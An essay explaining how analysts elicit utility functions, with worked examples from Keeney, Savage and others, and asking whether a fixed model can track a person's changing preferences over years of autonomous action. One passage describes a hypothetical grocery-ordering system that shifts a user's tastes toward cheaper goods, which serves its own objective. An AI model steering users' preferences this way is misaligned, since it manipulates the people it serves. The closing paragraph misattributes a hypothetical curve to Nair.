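# Eliciting utility functions for autonomous systems, and whether a fixed model can follow changing preferences

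## What does it mean to run a machine on a person's preferences?

Decision analysis is a set of methods for helping a person choose between actions when the results are uncertain. An analyst asks the person structured questions and turns the answers into numbers for how much the person wants each possible result. The analyst then calculates which action does best by those numbers. People use the approach in medicine, finance and public policy. Engineers can also put the numbers into a machine and let it act on them for months or years.

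In this field, a decision is the choice of one action from those available, and an outcome is what then happens. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gave the example of a cook making an omelet, with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth beside it that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the omelet, but the saucer then needs washing. For Savage, an outcome was anything that may happen to the person, including changes in health, the approval of friends and the well-being of others.

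A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome or option above another. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the option with the highest probability-weighted average is the one the person prefers.

### From a ranking to a calculation

Ranking outcomes does not determine how much utility to assign to each. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Assigning 1, 2 and 3 to Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff preserves that order, but so does assigning 1, 2 and 100. To find out how far Bangkok lies from the other two, the analyst offers her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that leads either to Cardiff or to Amsterdam. The analyst varies the chance of Cardiff until she has no preference between Bangkok and the lottery. If that happens at a chance of 3/4,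 Bangkok's utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

The end points are arbitrary, so Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would describe the same traveller equally well. For the same reason, the numbers cannot be used to compare people. Two travellers can have the same numbers even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it the least bad of three dull cities.

The numbers can now go into a formula. The expected utility of an action a is

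EU(a) = Σ Pr(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

where Pr(outcome | a) is the probability of an outcome if the person takes action a, U(outcome) is its utility, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Suppose the traveller can either confirm a booking for Bangkok or take a standby ticket, which gets her to Cardiff with probability 0.8 and leaves her with Amsterdam otherwise:

EU(booking) = 1 × 0.75 = 0.75

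EU(standby) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80

Standby is only slightly better, and either of two changes would reverse the choice. The chance of a seat to Cardiff might fall to 0.7, which would lower the value of standby to 0.70. Or the traveller might grow fonder of Bangkok, raising its utility on her scale to 0.9, even though nothing about the flights has changed. A machine with up-to-date flight data would detect the first change. But if it still used last year's utility of 0.75 for Bangkok, it would miss the second and keep choosing standby.

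### What the theorems establish

Why should anyone judge a gamble by its average? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer in 1944, for gambles with known probabilities. They set out four conditions on a person's preferences:

- The person can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good.
- If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
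- For any three outcomes in order of preference, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
- Where two gambles share a part, that part makes no difference to which of them she prefers.

A person meets all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents her choices, meaning she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

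In most real decisions, nobody supplies the probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has to judge the weather herself. Savage proved a theorem for such cases, deriving from a longer list of conditions both probabilities that represent a person's beliefs and utilities that represent her desires. A person's choices can reveal her beliefs. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, and the prize is worth the same to her either way, she presumably thinks heads is more likely.

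Consistent choices can be represented by numbers. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes the requirement as having preferences with a sufficiently rich and coherent structure. The theorems do not show that people carry out such sums in their heads or that their preferences are wise. A person with reckless or self-destructive wants can satisfy every condition.

The usual argument for consistent preferences is that inconsistency costs money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has A again but is 30 cents poorer, and a dealer could repeat the trades.

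Real people break the conditions, sometimes without feeling that they have made a mistake. In a famous case found by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. When the 66 per cent chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. No utility function over sums of money represents both choices. An analyst with such a client can persuade her to reconsider one of her answers, or can describe the outcomes in more detail, for instance by counting disappointment as part of the result. Otherwise, the analyst has to accept a model that misrepresents her.

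### Advising once and acting for years

An analyst interviews a person, called the informant, whose answers supply the utility function. Those answers can be wrong even when both are careful. According to *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, people make errors of judgment in these interviews because the analyst's methods are often unfamiliar to them.

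When the analyst is only advising, the client has a simple safeguard because she can reject a recommendation that conflicts with her own judgment. If she does, either she has misunderstood something or the model is wrong, and the two of them review her answers to find out which. Analysts expect to do this several times.

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. If it runs on a fixed model, meaning a utility function set beforehand and not revised while the system acts, a wrong number in that function leads directly to a wrong action. The person may notice the consequences later or not at all, and even if she notices, she may have no way to change the number.

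The theory was never meant to describe a process that unfolds this way. Savage wrote that his person decides "now" once for all, because the one decision is a plan that provides for every contingency. He also called it utterly ridiculous to apply this principle to a whole life, since people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess so completely. He advised isolating a small, manageable problem and applying the theory there, but admitted that he had no general rule for how to do this. A machine can do much of the planning that people cannot, but the informant still has to supply, at the start, a utility for every kind of outcome the machine might bring about in the years ahead, or at least a rule from which the machine can work it out.

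In 1999 Jon Doyle and Richmond Thomason, who studied automated decision-making, described a client who could not have done this. Aethelred goes to see a financial planner because he is restless at work, more timid about financial risk than he used to be, and uneasy about his health. He reduces all this to one goal, retiring at 60. The planner works through some scenarios, and Aethelred dislikes all of them. Asked why he wants to retire at 60, he realizes that he picked the number arbitrarily and has no very compelling reason for it. He has much better reasons for keeping his salary and benefits. The planner adds that a large proportion of early retirees are restless and dissatisfied. By the end of the meeting Aethelred wants something different, or at least weighs the things he cares about differently. He decides to put off the question of retirement for at least five years and to get more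 pleasure from his current job.

Doyle and Thomason stress that the planner neither brainwashed nor compelled him. As they see it, standard decision theory has no satisfactory account of what happened in that room, because it does not cover the rational revision of goals. They thought the difficulty arises "perhaps even more strongly" when someone acts in Aethelred's place, for example a manager hired to run his estate according to his preferences. Virtually every autonomous system, they argued, has to make decisions in settings that nobody foresaw, whether it is a spacecraft exploring the solar system or a cleaning robot under a child's bed. Such settings may call for preferences that the person has never formed. (Their own proposal was to draw on generic preferences, which rank kinds of things: a shopper might favour food stores that are quick to drive to over food stores that are cheap.)

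If a machine had taken Aethelred's opening sentence as its instruction, it would have started moving his savings and pension towards retirement at 60. It could have done so flawlessly, but Aethelred would not have seen the scenarios that made him change his mind, because they would have existed only in the machine's calculations.

### One changed order, five explanations

Aethelred changed his mind partly because he learned a fact about early retirees and partly because he discovered that he had never had much of a reason for his goal. A machine acting for someone over a long period has to distinguish between these kinds of change, usually with less information than the planner had. Suppose a system has ordered a woman's groceries for two years, including coffee every week. One day she cancels the coffee and asks for tea.

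She may have learned that coffee was keeping her awake. This is factual learning. She wanted to sleep well before and still does, but her choice has changed because her beliefs have. In the formula, the probability of a bad night after drinking coffee goes up and the utilities stay the same. A fixed utility function still works here, as long as it includes a value for sleep and the system corrects its probabilities.

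Or she may have lost her taste for coffee. If nothing she has learned accounts for that, it is a basic preference change, and the stored utility is now wrong. News can cause such a change without being a reason for it. A sociable man may lose all interest in parties after a death in the family, although the death told him nothing about parties. Economists have often been reluctant to accept such changes and have looked for an underlying want that stayed constant. On this view, someone who throws out last year's coat wanted to be fashionable all along. That is sometimes the better explanation, but the underlying wants can become so elaborate that it is simpler and more believable to say that the person's taste has changed.

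A third possibility is that she was tired and tapped the wrong line. Variation that comes from inattention, fatigue or the wording of a question is response noise, and the utility function should stay the same. Similarly, a person who likes tea and coffee equally may pick one haphazardly. Savage held that such a pick should not count as a preference, and he suggested testing for this by adding a tiny bonus to one option and seeing whether the choice follows it. He conceded that the test is partly circular, since the tester must already know what the person would regard as a small bonus.

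A person who prefers coffee may switch to tea because her coffee machine has broken. She still wants a hot drink in the morning without any trouble, so only her circumstances have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences illustrates the general point with someone whose preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A system that has stored "coffee over tea" will therefore treat the switch as a reversal of her preferences. One that has stored how much she values the results is more likely to interpret the switch correctly, but it also needs a model of how she turns goods into results, and economists who have tried to model that step have found it very difficult.

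Finally, the system itself may have caused the change. Suppose coffee became expensive and the system began sending tea instead. She put up with the tea at first, and after some months she asked for it. Her utilities have changed, just as they would have if she had gone off coffee on her own. If the system's objective favours cheap orders that she does not send back, the change helps the system meet that objective. Aethelred's planner also influenced him, but openly, by giving reasons that he could weigh and reject.

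The explanations can also be true together, and the list of orders will not show which of them apply. Savage wanted choices, not answers to introspective questions, to settle what a person prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. The difference matters in practice for the grocery system because the cancelled coffee is the same choice in each case, so the system needs other evidence to interpret it, such as a repair bill for the coffee machine, its own record of substitutions, or an answer from the woman herself.

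## How does an analyst build a utility function from a person's answers?

Most decisions worth analysing have more than one aim. In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend how to develop Mexico City's airports over the rest of the century. Analysts working with the ministry compared strategies on cost, capacity, safety, noise, travel time to the airport and the number of people who would have to move. A strategy could do well on noise and badly on cost, so someone had to judge how much extra cost a given reduction in noise was worth. The analysts got these judgments from the Director of Airports and built a utility function from them.

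One of the analysts later described the method in general terms. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, divides it into four steps:

1. Structure the problem. The analyst and the decision maker list the options and the objectives, and choose an attribute for each objective. An attribute is a scale that measures how far an option achieves the objective, such as minutes of travel time.
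2. Quantify the uncertainties. The analyst estimates how likely each option is to lead to each outcome, from data, simulations or expert judgment.
3. Quantify the preferences. The analyst questions the decision maker and builds the utility function.
4. Evaluate the options. The analyst calculates expected utilities, then varies the numbers to see whether the ranking holds.

Keeney considered the third step the weakest. A team might spend several years of staff time on a simulation, and the decision maker then had perhaps a week to weigh the results in his head. Keeney thought that for some problems it would be better to move a few months of that effort from the simulation to assessing the decision maker's preferences.

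### Turning a few answers into a curve

The analyst usually asks about one attribute at a time, holding the others fixed, and uses one of two standard kinds of question. In a probability-equivalent question, or standard gamble, the person adjusts the probability in a gamble until it is exactly as good as a sure outcome, as the traveller did when she placed Bangkok at 0.75. In a certainty-equivalent question, the probabilities are fixed and the person names a sure outcome that is exactly as good as the gamble. Both kinds should produce the same utility curve, but in practice the curves often differ.

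A standard gamble gives an outcome's utility directly. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) extends this to options with any number of possible outcomes. Each option is exactly as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and its expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble.

Certainty-equivalent questions take a little more arithmetic. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, printed the answers Keshavan Nair gave in a real interview. Nair was a vice president at one of the firms in Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of American engineering firms that worked on dams, pipelines and sites for nuclear power plants. One attribute was retained earnings, the money the company keeps, measured as a percentage of its fees. It ran from 0 per cent, with utility 0, to 8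 per cent, with utility 1.

| Gamble, with equal chances | Sure amount Nair found equally good | Utility of that amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 8% | 2% | 0.5 |
| 0% or 2% | 0.75% | 0.25 |
| 2% or 8% | 4% | 0.75 |
| 4% or 8% | 5.5% | 0.875 |

The gamble in the top row has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, so 2 per cent must have a utility of 0.5 too. In the next two rows, an even chance of 0 or 2 per cent therefore has an expected utility of 0.25, and an even chance of 2 or 8 per cent has an expected utility of 0.75. The analyst then draws a smooth curve through the points. Because each question builds on earlier answers, an error in the top row would shift every point below it. Keeney therefore added a check, in which Nair judged 4 per cent for certain to be as good as a gamble with a 0.75 chance of 8 per cent and a 0.25 chance of nothing. This again gives 4 per cent a utility of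 0.75.

The first gamble pays 4 per cent on average, yet Nair would have settled for 2. He was risk averse, and his curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Sometimes an analyst can go further and assume that a person's caution about a gamble stays the same when every outcome in it improves by the same amount. In that case, as Farquhar (1982), in *Utility Assessment Methods*, notes, the curve must be either a straight line or an exponential, and one answer is enough to fix it. Nair's top-row answer alone would give

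u(x) = (1 − e^(−0.305x)) / (1 − e^(−2.44))

where x is retained earnings in per cent. This formula gives 0.22, 0.77 and 0.89 for the amounts in the other three rows, where his answers gave 0.25, 0.75 and 0.875. For this attribute, three of the four questions did little more than confirm the shape.

Other curves need more care. Woodward-Clyde measured the formal training of its staff in degrees per professional, counting a bachelor's degree as one, a master's as two and a doctorate as three. More was better only up to a point, and in 1972 a company committee had put the best level at 2.25. When Keeney and Nair tabulated the mixes of staff that would produce each average, they saw that an average of 2.25 would require at least half the professionals to have doctorates if a quarter had only a bachelor's degree. Nair had no new information about engineers, but after seeing what 2.25 implied,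 he lowered the best level to 2.1.

### Combining the curves

Ten attributes at five levels each make 9,765,625 possible outcomes, too many for anyone to place on a scale one by one. Analysts therefore check for two properties that would give the person's preferences a simpler structure.

Preferential independence concerns trade-offs without risk. Two attributes are preferentially independent of the others if the person's ranking of combinations of those two does not depend on the levels of the others. Under this condition, if Nair would give up one point of retained earnings for five points of growth in the retirement plan, he would make the same exchange whether salaries are rising quickly or slowly.

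An attribute is utility independent of the others if the person's ranking of gambles on that attribute alone does not depend on the levels of the others. For retained earnings, this requires Nair's sure 2 per cent to remain as good as the gamble between 0 and 8 whatever happens to training or overseas business. The analyst can then use one curve for retained earnings in all circumstances.

Rationality doesn't require either property, and the Woodward-Clyde interviews included a reasonable exception. The analysts considered dividing salary increases into three attributes: raises for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates who hoped to become associates. But how much retained earnings it was worth giving up for the candidates' raises depended on how much the other two groups were getting. If those groups did well, it was fair to bring the candidates up to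 a similar level. The analysts kept a single salary attribute and relied on the committee to bear fairness in mind. They also found that basic pay and bonuses overlapped slightly, and accepted independence between them as an approximation.

Keeney proved what follows when the properties hold. Suppose there are at least three attributes. Take one of them, and suppose that it forms a preferentially independent pair with each of the others in turn, and that it is also utility independent of all the others. Then the person's utility function must have one of two forms. The additive form is

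u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

and the multiplicative form is

1 + k·u(x) = [1 + k·k₁u₁(x₁)] × [1 + k·k₂u₂(x₂)] × … × [1 + k·kₙuₙ(xₙ)]

Here u₁ to uₙ are the curves for the separate attributes, each running from 0 to 1. The scaling constants k₁ to kₙ lie between 0 and 1. If they add up to 1, the function is additive. If they do not, it is multiplicative, and the extra number k is the solution, other than zero and greater than −1, of

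1 + k = (1 + k·k₁) × (1 + k·k₂) × … × (1 + k·kₙ)

For two attributes, Keeney (1972) had shown that the same two forms follow if each attribute is utility independent of the other.

The analyst therefore needs only one curve and one scaling constant for each attribute. With ten attributes and about four answers per curve, the person gives about fifty answers instead of millions. Most of these answers require thinking about no more than two attributes at a time. When the conditions hold only roughly, the simple forms may still be good enough. *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1973) reports that additive models approximate other models rather well as long as more of each attribute is always better, or always worse.

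A scaling constant is the utility of an outcome that has one attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst. Its size depends on the range between the attribute's worst and best levels, though people often read it as the attribute's importance. If the best level of retained earnings in the analysis were 4 per cent instead of 8, the move from worst to best would matter less and the constant would be smaller. Woodward-Clyde's first attempt, in 1972, assigned weights to objectives without considering these ranges, which Keeney listed among its faults.

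### A worked example

Suppose an analyst questions the woman with the grocery system, who cares only about how much of her order arrives and whether it arrives on time. The numbers in this example are invented. The worst delivery is half the order, three hours late, and the best is the whole order on time. Suppose also that each attribute is utility independent of the other.

The analyst asks two standard gambles. A complete order that is three hours late is as good to her as a 0.6 chance of the best delivery and a 0.4 chance of the worst, so k₁ = 0.6. Half an order on time is as good as a 0.2 chance of the best delivery and a 0.8 chance of the worst, so k₂ = 0.2. The constants add up to 0.8, and the function is therefore multiplicative. To find k:

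1 + k = (1 + 0.6k)(1 + 0.2k) = 1 + 0.8k + 0.12k²

0.2k = 0.12k²

k = 0.2 / 0.12 = 5/3

For the best delivery, the product on the right of the multiplicative form is (1 + 0.6 × 5/3)(1 + 0.2 × 5/3) = 2 × 4/3 = 8/3. So 1 + (5/3)u = 8/3, which gives u = 1, as it should. Multiplied out, the whole function is

u = 0.6u₁ + 0.2u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂

The last term is a bonus for an order that is both complete and on time. Completeness and punctuality are worth more to her together because she needs both to cook the dinner she planned.

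Now suppose the system can choose between two couriers. Courier A delivers the complete order on time on half the days and gives the worst possible service on the other days. Courier B delivers the complete order three hours late on half the days and only half the order, on time, on the other days.

EU(A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

EU(B) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

The system should choose A. Both couriers have the same chance of bringing a complete order and the same chance of being punctual, so an additive function would score them equally. A scores higher with the bonus term because its complete orders are more often punctual. A third courier who reliably brings most of the order, a little late, with u₁ = 0.7 and u₂ = 0.5, would score 0.42 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.59 and beat both.

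### A nurse and twenty pilots

For his doctoral thesis, Keeney tried the two-attribute method on the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. *Illustrated Procedure for Assessing Multiattributed Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1972) describes the assessment. Hospitals at the time could keep whole blood for 21 days, so a blood bank with a large stock rarely ran short but threw away more blood than one with a small stock. The two attributes were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital did not have in stock and the percentage of blood that went out of date. Keeney first confirmed that the nurse's attitude to gambles on either attribute did not depend on the level of the other. He could then ask about each attribute separately and combine the answers.

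Keeney thought the resulting utility function represented her preferences reasonably well. She had a liberal arts degree and no formal scientific training, but she was interested, and the interview went smoothly. After similar experiences with other people, he came to suspect that a willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education in building a good utility function. Because a hospital orders blood repeatedly, a function like hers can rank standing ordering policies as well as single orders.

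The nurse's case rests on Keeney's own impression of the fit. An earlier experiment included a more direct test. In *Telling a computer how to evaluate multidimensional situations*, Yntema and Klem (1965) asked whether a machine could decide between any two alternatives as a particular person would. Twenty US Air Force pilots with long experience of landing in varied conditions judged how safe a landing would be, given the height of the cloud ceiling (100 to 5,000 feet), the visibility (a quarter of a mile to five miles) and the fuel that would remain at touchdown (15 to 250 gallons).

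Yntema and Klem called their method "interpolation between corners". Three attributes, each at its best or worst level, give eight extreme situations, which are the corners. The method gives each corner its own constant and uses a curve for each attribute to fill in the space between the corners. This form is more flexible than the multiplicative one because any pair of attributes can interact in its own way. But the number of corners doubles with each added attribute, so the ten attributes at Woodward-Clyde would have had 1,024 corners.

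Each pilot then picked the better landing situation in each of forty pairs. Yntema and Klem compared these choices with those implied by the pilot's function and found the results satisfactory. This test is better evidence than an analyst's impression because a function could have failed it. Wind, nearby aircraft and other factors stayed at a standard level throughout, so the results apply only to landings where those factors are normal. The test also measured agreement with the pilot, not with the accident rate. If a pilot underrated the danger of low fuel, a function that fitted him perfectly would contain the same error.

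### Checking the answers

The function that combines the curves can be wrong even if each curve is sound, and the scaling constants are the hardest part to get right. At Woodward-Clyde, Nair first ranked the constants. He imagined every attribute at its worst and asked which one he would most like to raise to its best. He chose retained earnings, then formal training, and so on. Next he compared attributes in pairs. He judged retained earnings of 3 per cent with no growth in the retirement plan to be as good as 30 per cent growth in the plan with no retained earnings. On his curve, retained earnings of 3 per cent have a utility of 0.66, so the constant for the retirement plan had to be 0.66 times the constant for retained earnings.

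Nine such comparisons fixed the ratios between the constants but not their size. To find the size, Keeney had to ask a question he called difficult. It involved two options. One was retained earnings of 8 per cent for certain, with the nine other attributes at their worst. The other was a gamble that would put all ten at their best or all ten at their worst. Keeney asked what probability of the best result would make the two options equally good, and Nair arrived at 0.67 by trial and error.

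Questions like this simplify the arithmetic but can be hard for the person to answer. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, explain that analysts asked about extreme levels because the resulting equations were easy to solve by hand. With a computer, the analyst could use less extreme outcomes and vary only two attributes at once. The program could also immediately show which other combinations were equally good according to the person's answers, and he could change those answers if he disagreed.

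Nair's constants added up to 4.505, far more than 1, which makes k negative and close to its lower limit of −1. In his function, unlike the grocery customer's, one good result can partly substitute for another. He would prefer to be sure of one of two good results, with even odds on which, than to have an even chance of both or neither. This matched the planning committee's general feeling that a company with high retained earnings could "take care of" its other problems.

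Nair's answer to the same question also depended on the period he had in mind. It was 0.75 when he thought of each attribute as the result for a single year, and 0.67 when he thought of it as an average over three years. A company can survive one year of poor salaries and training if it has money to repair the damage in the next, but waiting several years is much worse. The answers differed because they were about different outcomes, not because Nair had changed his mind. An analyst who recorded a number without its period could easily apply it to the wrong period.

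Farquhar considers consistency checks an essential step in building any utility function. The analyst usually asks for something that the earlier answers already imply, as Keeney did with the sure 4 per cent. When the answers clash, the analyst points this out and the person may revise one of them. Farquhar says such revisions are frequent because people understand their stated preferences better as they see what follows from them. For the clashes that remain, the analyst can keep the largest set of answers that agree with one another, or treat the differences as response noise and fit the curve that comes closest to all the answers.

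Another check is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes a number in the model and sees whether the recommended option changes. In the grocery example, the woman may be unsure about the constant of 0.2 for punctuality. Courier A scores 0.5 whatever that constant is. Courier B scores half the sum of 0.6 and the constant, so B overtakes A only if the constant exceeds 0.4. If she is confident that the constant lies between 0.1 and 0.3, A still beats B and she need not estimate it more precisely. The analyst can vary Courier A's reliability in the same way. With the constant at 0.2, A stays ahead of B until its share of good days falls below 40 per cent.

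Nair similarly reconsidered his answer of 0.67. Keeney calculated what other values would have implied, such as how good it would be to have both retained earnings and formal training at their best and everything else at its worst. Nair considered the results and kept 0.67.

### When the function is finished

None of these procedures proves that the function is correct. Winterfeldt and Fischer point out that the assumptions cannot be rigorously tested in complex real decisions, because the person would have to rank complicated alternatives consistently, and people ask for this kind of help because they cannot do that. In practice, an analyst stops when the person accepts what the function implies and the remaining doubts do not affect the choice. Farquhar mentions that the questioning may also have to end before there are enough points for a satisfactory curve.

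The stopping point depends on the options being compared. A rough constant is good enough for choosing between couriers A and B, but might not be for two nearly equal couriers. If the system later gets access to a new courier, somebody has to repeat the sensitivity analysis, because the earlier one does not cover the new choice.

The people who built Woodward-Clyde's utility function expected to revise it. The company's planning committees had already updated its objectives in 1973 and 1974. Nair took the other members of the 1974 committee through the same questions, and small changes based on their answers produced a consensus function for the company. The directors used it to discuss their disagreements and support their own judgment, and did not intend to follow it blindly. Keeney wrote that the function would "no doubt go through additional metamorphoses" as the needs and preferences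 of the people at the company changed, and that reviewing the curves and trade-offs would be "a continuing activity". For example, the Pension Reform Act of 1974 had already changed the rules on whether pension trusts could invest in company stock, which was likely to alter the value of growth in the retirement plan relative to the other attributes.

The analysts in Mexico City used their utility function to support one recommendation about airports that would operate for decades. They also used a second model, which scored strategies higher if they left the government free to adapt its policy when necessary. This allowed for changes to the plan, but not for changes in what the Director of Airports wanted.

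Revising a utility function was also laborious with the tools of the time. Keeney and Sicherman wrote that one of the main shortcomings of existing practice was the lack of an efficient way to "update" a decision maker's preferences. Their program let the user save a utility function in a file, reload it months later, change a constant and recalculate the ranking immediately. But none of its commands checked whether the stored preferences were still current, so the user had to notice when they had changed.

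## What does a fixed utility function take for granted?

A user of Keeney and Sicherman's program could reload a utility function after some months and rank new options with it at once. That makes sense only if four things are true:

- The informant had the preferences before the analyst asked about them.
- Her answers follow expected utility.
- The outcomes leave out nothing that matters to her.
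- Her tastes stay the same, whatever time or the system does.

Few analysts would say that all four are exactly true, but each has a serious defence.

If preferences exist before anyone asks about them, they are like body temperature, which a person has whether or not anyone measures it and which a bad thermometer does not change. Slovic quotes this comparison, by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, in *The Construction of Preference*. The evidence that preferences exist beforehand is that people repeat their answers. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* reports that people's direct assessments of air pollution policies were quite reliable over two weeks, even though the policies involved costs, illness and deaths. But someone who is asked the same question in the same format may work out the same answer twice without having held it in between, so repetition is weaker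 evidence than it seems.

The analyst needs expected utility to turn answers into numbers. Keeney gave Nair's sure 2 per cent a utility of 0.5 only because he assumed that Nair gave an even chance a weight of one half. The usual defence is that expected utility describes how people ought to choose, and that a client who wants to choose well will correct any answers that conflict with it. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, accept expected utility as the right standard for advice, and add that none of its rivals was ready for that use. But they point out that eliciting utilities is a descriptive activity, so the analyst has to work with the answers people give, which may not meet the standard.

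### Small worlds

Savage called a manageable problem that a person isolates from the rest of life a "small world". In his example, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. Owning the convertible is a gamble, although all three results look certain. The convertible will suit Jones much better if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country, and he will regret buying any car if illness in the family leaves him short of money. Its utility is therefore an average over holidays and illnesses that the description of the problem leaves out.

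Some averaging of this kind is unavoidable, and it does no harm as long as the hidden probabilities stay the same and do not depend on which option the person chooses.

The woman with the grocery system shows what happens when they change. She gave a complete order that arrives three hours late a utility of 0.6. Suppose that half her evenings are quiet, when such a delivery is worth 0.9 to her, and that she has guests on the other half, when it is worth 0.3. (These numbers are invented, and they take the best and worst deliveries to be worth 1 and 0 on either kind of evening.) Then

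U(late) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

If she starts having guests on four evenings out of five, the figure should be

U(late) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Her tastes have not changed. The system may even have information about the guests from her calendar, but it cannot use it, because the probability of guests is already included in a utility. The analyst could have asked about the two kinds of evening separately, but every such distinction adds questions, and the analyst has to know in advance which distinctions will matter.

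### Tastes that stay the same

George Stigler and Gary Becker gave the best-known defence of stable tastes in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They argued that economists should treat tastes as constant over time and similar between people, because economists could explain any behaviour by saying that tastes changed, but couldn't use that explanation to predict behaviour. For example, when a person listens to more and more music, they argued that the wish to enjoy music is constant, but practice has made the person a more skilled listener who enjoys each hour more.

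This is a useful discipline for an economist, who can look afterwards for the change in skill, price or income. It is less useful to someone building a machine, because even if Stigler and Becker were right about music, a utility function defined over hours of listening would go out of date as the listener's skill grew.

James March, who studied decision-making in organizations, argued in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978) that a choice depends on two guesses, one about its future consequences and one about the person's future preferences for those consequences. Decision theorists had worked hard on the first guess, but March criticized them for usually assuming that present preferences would last. He saw that preferences are often vague, contradictory and changing, and that people know their choices help to form them, as when someone takes up opera in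 the hope of coming to like it. He thought ambiguous goals were often a form of intelligence, so he did not regard all of this as a fault for the analyst to remove.

### Questions that should agree

Experiments bear most directly on whether people's answers follow expected utility. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, listed five choices that an analyst makes in setting the questions:

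- which number the person supplies, such as the sure amount or the probability
- which probabilities and amounts appear in the gambles
- whether the gambles involve gains, losses or both
- whether the person takes on a risk or gets rid of one, for instance by selling a lottery ticket
- what story surrounds the gamble.

According to expected utility theory, none of these should affect the curve. *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), the version they published a year later, reported experiments in which all five affected it.

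They also sorted 28 utility curves from earlier studies by the kind of question used to elicit them. Each curve covered business results above and below some target. Of the 17 curves from questions about sure amounts, 16 were risk seeking below the target and 13 were risk averse above it. The pattern was nearly reversed in the 11 curves from questions about probabilities, with 9 risk averse below the target and 8 risk seeking above it. But the curves came from different people in different studies, so the people may have differed as well as the questions.

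Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) removed that doubt in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* by asking the same people both kinds of question. Nair said that a sure 2 per cent was as good as an even chance of 0 or 8 per cent. In their test, he would later be asked what chance of 8 per cent, rather than 0, would make the gamble as good as a sure 2 per cent. He should answer 0.5 even if he misjudges probabilities, because he would misjudge the same probability in both questions.

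Hershey and Schoemaker ran four experiments, covering gains and losses and both orders of asking, and found serious inconsistencies in every one, in a pattern that random error could not explain. They preferred the explanation that people treat the fixed sure amount as already theirs. Nair's gamble would then look like a chance to gain 6 points and a risk of losing 2, and a person who particularly dislikes losses would want better odds before accepting it.

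*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) shows the size of the gap in a later experiment, which questioned 65 economics students at the University of Murcia in five sessions at least a week apart. In one question, the students imagined living for 24 years with some difficulty in walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety. They judged this to be as good as a gamble with a 0.68 chance (the median answer) of 24 years in full health, and death otherwise. In the next session, each student was given a gamble with their own earlier probability and asked how many years in the poor state would be equally good. The answer should have been 24, but the median was 27. When the answer should have been 13 years, the median was 17, and when it should have been 38, the median was 42. The students' answers were mostly too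 high, whereas wavering should have produced errors in both directions.

The choice of probability matters too. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, criticized the standard methods for producing a different curve at each probability level. To see how this can happen, take a formula that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed for the weight w that people give to a probability p of winning:

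w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. Suppose a woman weights probabilities this way and values every dollar equally, so her true utility curve is a straight line. The analyst offers her various chances of winning $100 and asks what sure amount she would find as good as each chance.

| Chance of $100 | Sure amount she names | Utility the analyst records | True utility |
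|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 50% | $42 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 75% | $57 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The analyst's first point falls slightly below Nair's true line with 25 per cent gambles, above it with 50 per cent gambles, and well above it with 75 per cent gambles. McCord and de Neufville also objected to chains of questions like the one Nair answered, because a bias may grow from one question to the next. They recommended comparing gambles only with other gambles.

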